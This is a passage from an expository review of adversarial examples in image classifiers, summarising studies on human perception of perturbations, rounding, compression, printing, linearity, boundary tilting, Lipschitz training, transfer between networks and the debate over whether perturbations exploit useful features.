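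To check whether people made extra mistakes only because the perturbation had degraded the picture, Elsayed and colleagues also showed images with the same perturbation flipped upside down, which hardly affected the networks. On cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one. In another test, both available answers were wrong. For example, participants might have to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane that the attack had altered to make networks classify it as a dog. They chose the attacker's class more often than expected by chance.

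These perturbations were 32 levels in size (40 in the test with no right answer), which the researchers chose because people could see them. The results therefore provide little evidence about imperceptible changes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used perturbations of 2 to 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, choosing which of two versions of a photograph looked more like a given class.

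In the strictest experiment, participants compared two versions of a photograph that showed neither of the target classes. For example, one version of an omelette was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were sometimes asked to choose the more cat-like image and sometimes the more truck-like one, so a preference for the cleaner image couldn't explain the results. Across all perturbation sizes, they agreed with the networks about 6 percentage points more often than chance. At a perturbation size of 2 levels, they agreed on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 85.3% for a network that the attack had not used.

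The effect at 2 levels was statistically reliable but tiny, and it appeared only when the object in the picture couldn't help people choose. When participants had to label a single image, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels. So the perturbations can slightly affect human vision, but people are far less sensitive to them than networks are.

Studies disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could anticipate a machine's labels for a wide range of images. Many of those images, such as television static and collages of features, were not subtle changes to photographs. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell to near chance after the researchers controlled the choice of images and answers. Near-chance agreement could still mean a rate of 52%, which only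 a large experiment could distinguish from guessing.

### Rounding to 256 levels

Attack software usually treats pixel values as continuous, but ordinary image files store whole levels, so saving the result rounds a change of 0.4 levels to zero and a change of 0.6 to one.

Rounding hardly affects a perturbation of eight whole levels. Even if some changes are fractional, rounding shifts each value by at most half a level and doesn't tend to cancel the attack. A minimum-norm perturbation can be smaller than this rounding error, and rounding would erase it completely if it were spread evenly at less than half a level per value. Real perturbations are uneven, so parts of them survive, though perhaps too little to keep the image across the decision boundary.

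Carlini and Wagner let pixel values vary continuously during the attack and rounded them at the end. If rounding weakened the attack, they searched among images with whole-number pixel values, changing one value at a time, and this search never failed to repair it. DDN needs no separate repair because it rounds at every step and can correct the rounding error in later steps.

The famous panda perturbation is close to the smallest change a standard 8-bit file can store. On GoogLeNet's input scale it comes to about nine tenths of an 8-bit level, which rounding would enlarge to a full level, although Elsayed and colleagues describe it as too small to store in such a file.

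Carlini and Wagner also report that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. Flipping that bit raises an even value by one and lowers an odd value by one, so 128 can become 129 but not 127. This is more restrictive than an L∞ budget of one level, which lets the attacker move most values either way.

Their measured L∞ changes averaged about 1 level for untargeted attacks, 1.5 for random targets and 2.5 for the hardest targets. These averages support a more modest claim, that one level was typically enough to cause some wrong answer but a chosen label often took more. The researchers call a lowest-bit change impossible to see, but they didn't test this on viewers. It is plausible, since even two-level changes barely influenced people in the later experiments.

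### Compression, resizing and the camera

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the finest patterns most coarsely, because people notice their loss least. A perturbation that varies from pixel to pixel depends heavily on those patterns.

Resizing can also weaken or remove the changes. A simple way to halve an image's width and height is to replace each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average. If the attack changed the four values by +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels, the changes cancel. If the signs are random, the typical change halves to 4 levels. A change of +8 across a broad area remains +8.

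Kurakin and colleagues tested several kinds of processing on adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images, made with a budget of 16 levels. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier gets right after processing. Changing the brightness or contrast undid under 5% of attacks by FGSM and the basic iterative method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid many more, including as many as 80% to 90% of iterative attacks. FGSM was the most durable method throughout, and no type of processing undid every attack.

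They also printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and classified the photos with Inception v3. Software used codes in the corners of each page to find and straighten the images. They held the phone roughly parallel to the page in ordinary indoor light and made no effort to help the perturbations survive.

The least-likely-class attack in the table is iterative and targets the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. The last column covers images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing, and the other columns cover randomly chosen images.

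| Attack and budget | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photos | Attacks undone | Undone among confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 16 levels | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| FGSM, 2 levels | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative, 16 levels | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative, 2 levels | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least likely class, 16 levels | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
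| Least likely class, 2 levels | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

The least-likely-class attack almost always succeeded when the images were supplied as files, but it was the weakest attack on photographed prints. At 16 levels, the network correctly classified 60.0% of the photographed images altered by this attack, compared with 71.1% of photographed originals. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on finely matched pixel values, which printing and photography disturb. FGSM makes a cruder change, and much of it survives printing and photography. Each row comes from about 100 images per test, so small differences between rows mean little.

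Iterative attacks that fooled the network with high confidence before printing failed more often afterwards than iterative attacks on randomly chosen images, perhaps because the extra confidence depended on details that printing easily destroys. The destruction rate understates the damage to targeted attacks, because an attack still counts as surviving if the network gives the photograph a wrong label other than the target.

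Distance and angle also make attacks harder. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that photographing prints from different distances severely disrupted most attacks. Those attacks, like the ones Kurakin and colleagues used, were designed without accounting for the camera. An attacker can account for it by averaging gradients over many random rotations, sizes and lighting conditions, as with randomised defences, but the resulting perturbations tend to be easier to see. Elsayed and colleagues reproduce a picture of a cat, altered by another group so that a network would call it a computer from many viewpoints, that has visibly computer-like features.

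### Control of every pixel

Kurakin and colleagues note that someone attacking a robot or a surveillance camera can't set individual pixel values. The usual reply is that many classifiers receive files. Anyone who uploads a photograph, attaches an image to an email or streams a video chooses every pixel value they send. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) gives the example of a user who adds imperceptible changes to copyrighted images to make them harder to detect online.

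An attacker can control every pixel of an uploaded image, but many websites resize and recompress uploads, so the attacker may not control every pixel the classifier receives. An attacker who knows what processing the site uses can account for it when computing the changes. Someone who can alter files already in a classifier's image archive has more direct control over its input.

Gilmer and colleagues raise a different objection, that real attackers seldom need a small change even when they control every pixel. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. A spammer can design an image from scratch. People who stream a boxing match illegally do control every pixel, but their viewers will put up with obvious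 cropping, so the streamers have no reason to keep the change within 8/255.

A subtle attack may go undetected for longer and be easier to deny. But an attacker who can't find a subtle change can make a visible one or start from a different picture, so a defence that stops only small perturbations would leave these options open.

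## How sensitivity depends on direction and image size

A dense adversarial perturbation often looks like random noise, but it changes a classifier's score far more than random noise of the same size does. The attacker picks the sign of each pixel's change so that the effects on the score add up, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel. An attack therefore measures the classifier's response in its most sensitive directions and gives little information about how ordinary disturbances, such as camera noise, affect it.

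### Random noise and aligned changes

For a linear score with n weights of size m, changing every input value by ε, with signs that match the weights, shifts the score by εmn. If the signs are random, each value contributes either +εm or −εm. The total shift then has an average of zero and a standard deviation of εm√n, so a typical random change has 1/√n of the effect of an aligned one. For an ImageNet input of 150,528 values, that is about 1/388.

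In the earlier example with m = 0.001, changing every value by one brightness level gives an aligned shift of 0.59 and a typical random shift of 0.0015. For a typical random shift to reach 2, the lead in the cat example, each value would have to change by about 1,300 levels, but an image file has only 256.

Szegedy and colleagues showed the same contrast on MNIST in 2013. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

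Geometry explains much of this. A digit has 784 values, and the square root of 784 is 28, so the adversarial changes had an L2 length of about 0.06 × 28 = 1.7, while the noise had a length of about 28. But the noise's component along any one direction fixed in advance had a standard deviation of only 1, less than the 1.7 the attack needed.

Weaker noise caused few errors in two small networks with two hidden layers. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on 5.0% of them in one network and 4.3% in the other. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 and 0.065 made the same networks misclassify every image.

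### How much larger the noise has to be

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the square-root rule from linear scores to classifiers with curved decision boundaries. If the boundary is flat enough, random noise changes the label only when its L2 length is about √d times that of the smallest adversarial perturbation, where d is the number of values in the image.

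This makes the distances found by minimum-norm attacks easy to interpret. Noise of length r√d, spread over d values, changes each value by about r. Rony and colleagues found adversarial examples for an Inception v3 network at an average L2 distance of 0.38. Random noise would therefore have to change each value by roughly 0.38, or 97 brightness levels, to fool the network, while the adversarial change averages about a fifth of a level.

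The theorem also shows that an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one that changes the label. With a random 1% of the directions, the factor is only 10, because those directions contain on average 1% of the gradient's squared length and so about a tenth of its length. An attacker therefore doesn't have to find one exact direction. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this with a perturbation made only of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", faintly superimposed at many positions and sizes. The altered image looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

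The theorem measures size in L2 and makes the strong assumption that the boundary between each pair of nearby classes is smooth and nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its most curved point. For the theorem to cover pure noise on an input of 150,528 values, this radius would have to be more than 750,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. They estimated the curvature of real boundaries from two-dimensional slices. Their estimates met the requirement only when the attacker could choose from about a thousandth of the directions, which is still about 150.

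In experiments on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average perturbation was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length for m as small as d/100. The √d factor for pure noise is an extrapolation beyond those measurements.

### How linear networks are near an image

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear models. Some measurements support this explanation. For example, Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly as an image is moved toward an adversarial one. The correlation between distance and logit was above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of each of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

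A correlation of 0.9 is weaker evidence of linearity than it sounds. If the logit rose with the cube of the distance, its slope at the original image would be zero, but the correlation would still be about 0.92. The attack also chose the point where the line ends, so the line may not be typical of other directions.

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) tested this more directly in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*. They used only the logits and gradients at the original image to predict how large a perturbation would be needed to change each MNIST test image's label. Their formula divides the leading class's logit lead by the rate at which the perturbation shrinks it. The predictions were accurate when the required perturbation was small and less accurate when it was larger.

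They also found that the accuracy lost to FGSM rises roughly in proportion to ε when ε is small. Their explanation is that many images have almost no gap between their top two logits, and that very small gaps are about as common as slightly larger ones, so doubling ε roughly doubles the number of images whose predicted label changes. With ε at 0.2 brightness levels, a change too small to store in an ordinary image file, the ImageNet models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy.

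The linear approximation of the loss is less reliable at larger budgets, which include points further from the image, where the gradient's direction can differ more. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measures linearity by gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point within the L∞ budget, averaged over images. It equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout the region and is close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. The error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the perturbation's L2 length.

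Adversarial training with FGSM shows the effect of the perturbation's length, because it works only if the one-step estimate is good across the whole budget. On CIFAR-10, this training produced robust networks for budgets up to 6/255. Starting each step from a random point raised the limit to 9/255, but at 10/255 the networks had no robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps only because it makes the perturbation shorter on average. At a budget of 8/255 without random starts, shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised robust accuracy from 36.35% to 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts.

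In one run at 8/255, the failure happened within a single pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

This fits poorly with the claim that linearity causes adversarial examples. The network was nearly linear while it had some real robustness, and it was strongly curved once PGD could fool it on every image. A linear function is vulnerable only if it is steep relative to the correct class's lead over the other classes. Linearity does make adversarial examples easy to find, because a single gradient gives the right direction over the whole region.

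### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) challenge the linear explanation more directly, disputing the εmn argument that a fixed change per pixel has more effect in a larger image. They argue that the ordinary score $w \cdot x$ also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's relative effect need not change.

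They tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST with a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. They trained one on the usual 28 × 28 images and another on versions enlarged to 200 × 200, which have 51 times as many pixels. Both misclassified 2.7% of digits. To fool them on 99% of digits, an L2 attack needed a length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. These lengths come to 42 and 40 brightness levels per pixel, so the larger images were hardly more vulnerable.

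They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, and its left half is noise. The right half is black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise and weight the whole right half equally. An attacker who follows the gradient to the boundary turns the right half mid-grey, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

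Their alternative explanation is that natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction of little variation without changing many answers on natural images, but the tilt brings the boundary very close to those images.

Suppose each image has two features, a and b. In one class a = −1 and in the other a = 1, while b varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001 in both classes. A classifier that uses the sign of a has its boundary a distance of 1 from the images. A classifier that uses the sign of a + 99b gives almost the same answers, because 99b is typically about 0.1, too small to outweigh a. But its boundary is only $1/\sqrt{1+99^2} \approx 0.01$ away, so an attacker can cross it by changing b by just over 0.01 and barely changing a.

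Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two classes' average images. In the example, this angle is about 89 degrees. They found that overfitting can produce such large angles. When they replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with noise, a classifier with a suitable penalty on large weights tilted by only 3 degrees. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise images, and tilted by 87 degrees. The perturbations that fooled it were faint and fine-grained, like those that fool ImageNet networks.

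On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees, and test error was lowest between those extremes. Preprocessing can have an even larger effect. After the researchers rescaled the data so that every direction had equal variance, a change of about $10^{-18}$ was enough to alter the answer of a classifier that misclassified only 1.5% of ordinary test digits.

These experiments show that a linear classifier can be accurate and extremely fragile, and that high dimension alone does not make it fragile. Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that deep networks are fragile for the same reason, but the experiments don't show this. The results are consistent with Carlini and Wagner's measurements, since a tilted boundary can be flat. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would turn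 the gradient towards directions in which natural images vary.

### Gradient size and image size

For an L∞ attack, the linear estimate of the gain in loss is ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient. If that estimate is good, networks with larger gradient norms should be easier to fool. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained many convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10, varying the kind and strength of robust training. They then attacked the networks using PGD with a budget of 1.3 brightness levels. Vulnerability closely followed the average gradient norm, and the training method made little difference among networks with the same norm.

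The gradient of the loss is an imperfect measure of sensitivity, because multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the gradient without changing any of the classifier's answers. In *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) propose averaging a distance estimate like DeepFool's over a test set. The estimate is the leading class's advantage divided by the norm of that advantage's gradient. Scaling the logits doesn't change this ratio, but the estimate is linear, so it becomes less accurate at larger distances.

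Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then asked how the gradient norm depends on the size of the image. Designers usually start training from random weights whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a unit with d inputs, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. Each gradient entry then also has a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Summing d such entries gives an L1 norm proportional to

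$$d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \sqrt d.$$

An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the theory predicts that an untrained network for ImageNet is seven times as sensitive to the same change per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, which holds the size of the weights fixed, would give a factor of 49.

The proof covers many fully connected and convolutional designs, but not residual networks such as ResNet, and it applies only before training, when the weights are still random and independent. For trained networks the evidence is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 × 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of weights at each size. The gradient norm still grew with √d and vulnerability rose with it, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence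 on size and, at high enough strength, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

Two years earlier, Tanay and Griffin had found no such growth when they enlarged images of digits. The difference may come from how the classifiers learn. If each pixel becomes four identical copies, a linear classifier can give each copy a quarter of the old weight. This leaves both the score and the gradient's L1 norm unchanged, and a penalty on large weights favours that solution. A network that starts from random weights gives the four copies unrelated weights. Differences among these weights have no effect on training images, where the copies are always equal, so training does little to remove them. An attacker can exploit them by moving the copies in different directions. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, copying pixels creates directions in which the data don't vary at all, and the random starting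 weights tilt the boundary along them.

In line with this account, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that the gap grew with √d. They suggest that away from its training images, a network tends to behave as it did before training.

Cubuk and colleagues had also argued in 2017 that high dimension is not what makes adversarial examples common, because errors grow with ε in the same way on small and large images. The two findings are compatible because this argument concerns the shape of the error curve, and two networks can both lose accuracy in proportion to ε even if one loses it seven times as fast.

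### Limiting how far a network can stretch a change

The gradient describes the network's sensitivity at a single point. A local Lipschitz constant covers a whole neighbourhood. For a function φ near an image x, it is the smallest number L for which

$$\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

holds for every x′ in the neighbourhood. In other words, the function stretches no nearby change by more than a factor of L. Suppose cat leads dog by 2 and the constant for that lead is 4. No perturbation shorter than 2/4 = 0.5 can then make dog overtake cat, provided the neighbourhood extends that far. DeepFool's formula for the distance to a boundary does the same division with the gradient at one point, so it gives an estimate, whereas the Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee.

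Computing the constant exactly is intractable even for two-layer networks, so researchers use bounds. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the stretching in each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers and got figures between 2.75 and 11. The bound for the whole network, ignoring its normalisation steps, is the product of these eight figures, about 790,000. The true constant may be much smaller, because the network reaches this bound only if every layer's output lies in the next layer's most sensitive direction. A small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but this one is far too large to guarantee anything, and its size doesn't prove that they exist.

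Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tried to reduce the stretching directly. Their network turns each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second stage assigns the image to the class of the nearest stored example, or prototype. If the nearest correct prototype is at distance 3 and the nearest wrong one at distance 5, the embedding can move by up to (5 − 3)/2 = 1 without changing the answer. If the network stretches any change to the image by at most a factor of 2, the image can change by up to 0.5.

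During training, the researchers added Gaussian noise to each image and penalised the network whenever the embedding moved more than 0.032 times as far as the image. The table compares prototype classifiers trained with and without this penalty. The distances are the average L2 changes that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed. Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no penalty | Clean accuracy, penalty | Distance, no penalty | Distance, penalty |
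|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.82% | 98.09% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.18% | 76.49% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.40% | 67.19% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

The penalty nearly doubled the distance on MNIST without reducing accuracy. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.20, the MNIST classifier kept about 53% accuracy, while the accuracy of every model trained without the penalty fell almost to zero. That test used a single run of 40 steps, so a stronger attack might lower the 53% figure. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and did not increase the distance. On Imagenette, it lowered clean accuracy by 9.2 points, and the increase in distance was within the variation between training runs.

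Khan and colleagues found that the networks exceeded the limit on 25% of sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10. The average stretch was 0.028 on MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10. They therefore describe the robustness as measured, not guaranteed.

Even on MNIST, the average stretch can be far below the worst case, because random noise mostly misses the sensitive directions. The MNIST embedding has only 16 numbers, so at any image it responds to at most 16 independent directions out of 784. If the network is roughly linear over these small distances, an average stretch of 0.028 for random noise implies a stretch of at least about 0.2 in the most sensitive direction, which is six times the limit. The penalty still discourages large stretches because they raise the average, but sampling noise is a poor way to check that none remain.

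A small constant isn't enough for robustness either. Halving every distance in the embedding halves the constant, but it also halves the distances between prototypes, so the protected region around the image stays the same size. A network that gives every image the same embedding has a constant of zero but can't tell classes apart.

### Reading a perturbation map

Papers often print a perturbation as a picture, magnified to make it visible. After an FGSM step, the picture shows the direction in which each value moved, but not how much each pixel matters to the classifier. Every value moves by the same amount, except where clipping reduces the change.

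In the three-value example with gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.1, the step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the first value accounts for two thirds of the estimated gain. A gradient of (0.01, −5, 0.01) gives the same step, although nearly all the gain comes from the second value. A map of a single L2 step is more informative because that step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries.

Multiplying the change in each pixel value by its gradient entry estimates how much that change contributed. The estimate is unreliable after a long PGD run because the gradient changes along the way. Restoring part of the image to its original values and rerunning the classifier tests more directly whether the changes to that part were necessary.

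A map also shows only one of many perturbations that would have worked. The perturbations Mądry and colleagues found around a single image were nearly perpendicular to each other, so a pixel that is brighter in one map may be darker in another.

Keeping only the signs of a classifier's weights and ignoring their sizes can hide a pattern that a person would recognise. Goodfellow and colleagues saw no obvious connection between the sign pattern that fooled their classifier of 3s and 7s and the difference between the two digits. Tanay and Griffin looked at the classifier's weights, including their sizes, and found that they resembled the average 3 minus the average 7.

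## Which image features the perturbations exploit

A dense perturbation usually looks like coloured static when magnified. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that perturbations computed on one network often also fool another that was trained separately. This suggests that they exploit more than accidents of the first network's weights, since otherwise they would affect the second network no more than random noise of the same size.

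### Transfer between networks

They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained a smaller and a larger network on the first half, and another network with the smaller design on the second half. They then computed the smallest perturbations that fooled the smaller first-half network on test digits, and tested the other two networks on the altered digits. The table gives the error rates, with perturbation sizes as root-mean-square changes in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

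| Change to the test digits | Network with other layer sizes, same half | Network with the same layer sizes, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Perturbation, average size 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Perturbation enlarged to size 0.1 | 98% | 43% |

A minimum-norm perturbation moves an image just past the first network's boundary, so it won't fool the second network if that network's boundary is even slightly further away. The enlarged perturbations are therefore the better test. For the other pairs of networks trained on different halves of the data, they caused error rates between 22% and 50%.

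Perturbations transferred less consistently between different kinds of model. Those made for a network with two layers of 100 units produced error rates of 6.6% on a network with two layers of 200 units and 2% on a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input). A heavily penalised linear classifier got 21.1% of the perturbed digits wrong, but it already got 21.2% of the unaltered digits wrong.

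Networks with no training images in common can share weaknesses, which suggests that the weaknesses come partly from the data. Transfer alone doesn't show whether the networks have learned something that helps them recognise digits or make the same mistake only because they have similar designs.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the perturbations exploit patterns that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

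$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Suppose two measurements of an image each separate the classes. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of each measurement matches the correct class about 84% of the time, and after scaling both have a usefulness of 0.71. If an attacker can change either measurement by 0.2, the usefulness of the first falls to 0.57. The usefulness of the second falls to −0.71, and its sign then matches the wrong class about 84% of the time.

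Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any feature that predicts the label, so it doesn't favor the first measurement over the second. A person who can't see a change of 0.2 would never think to use the second. On this account, a faint pattern changes the network's answer because the pattern was good evidence in the training data, so the network isn't malfunctioning.

### Training a network on the perturbations

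Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building a training set in which only the perturbations pointed to the right classes:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, and use PGD to alter the image until the network gives that answer.
3. Label the altered image with the wrong class.
4. Train a new network, from scratch, on these images and labels alone.
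5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with wrong labels. In one version, the wrong labels were chosen at random. In the other, each class took the label of the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". The L2 budget was the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the ImageNet experiment, which used nine broad groups of classes. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

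| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that had learned from the visible objects in the last row's training set would call test cats "deer" and score close to zero, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The new CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the label predicted by the rule for only 16.2%, so it must have learned to recognize deer partly from faint changes to pictures of cats.

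A control experiment supports this reading. When the researchers computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the rule's label for 65.5%. Those perturbations evidently contained too little usable information about the target class to outweigh the visible objects.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the training image. A network trained normally on the resulting images kept 48.2% accuracy under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for a network trained normally on the original images. At a budget of 0.5, their accuracies were 21.9% and zero, while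 adversarial training on the original images gave 70.9%. The altered data therefore gave the new network only part of the adversarially trained network's robustness.

The account would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks would pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a fixed-rule set made with a ResNet-50. As the account predicts, the designs that learned most from it were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five designs is a small sample, but the prediction could easily have failed.

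### Leaked cues and copied networks

Other researchers repeated and varied these experiments in a published discussion. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the new networks might have learned from robust features. When the labels are random, visible features have no correlation with them, so even a slight push towards the target class creates a correlation. Goh trained a linear model on only ten features, taken from a robust linear classifier. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random-label set, so part of the 63.3% could come from robust features, and a more complex model might find more. With the fixed-rule set it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result is sounder evidence, though lower.

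*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when they have not been perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it had labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of test images correctly. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing. A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures and those labels, classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly.

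Wallace concludes that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them, a process known as distillation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that description but doesn't see it as a rival explanation. They argue that the new network copies the first network's features, not its weights, since it may have a different design. Those features would not help on ordinary test images unless they were useful.

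The reply is persuasive for the fixed-rule set, where every cat is labeled "deer" regardless of how it looks. Without the perturbations, these labels would contain no information about any network's mistakes, and a network trained on them would just learn the rule. So the perturbations must have supplied the information about the correct classes, even if networks can also learn from other kinds of wrong label.

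### Perturbations that contain no useful features

The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who designed perturbations to exploit only one network's peculiarities. The attacker trains ten other networks for the same task and minimises

$$L(f,\, x+\delta,\, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,\, x+\delta,\, y),$$

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class and y is the true class. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other ten on the right one. Any pattern that all networks read as evidence for the target raises the second term, so the attack avoids it.

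The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The last two columns give the results of repeating the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule.

| Attack | Fools the original network | Transfers to a newly trained network | Relabelling: correct label | Relabelling: rule's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

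The new attack fooled its target about as often as PGD did, but its perturbations rarely transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the correct classes. A network therefore has adversarial examples of both kinds close to the same image, and the attack determines which kind an attacker finds.

Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data have no fragile features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple linear classifier withstands L∞ changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and changes of 0.01 then altered its predictions on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier had similarly become fragile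 when it fitted noise images.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing faults such as overfitting won't remove every adversarial example. They also point out that the perturbations that failed to transfer were the ones a classifier couldn't learn useful features from, as their explanation of transfer predicts.

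Nakkiran's table seems to weaken one of their arguments. They note that their fixed-rule network followed the perturbations more often than the visible objects, 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's PGD version, which used a different norm and budget, the network followed the visible objects more often, 40.4% to 23.7%. But 23.7% is still far above what a network would score if the perturbations were meaningless, so the existence of useful non-robust features doesn't depend on which of the two the network follows more often.

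### Useful for what?

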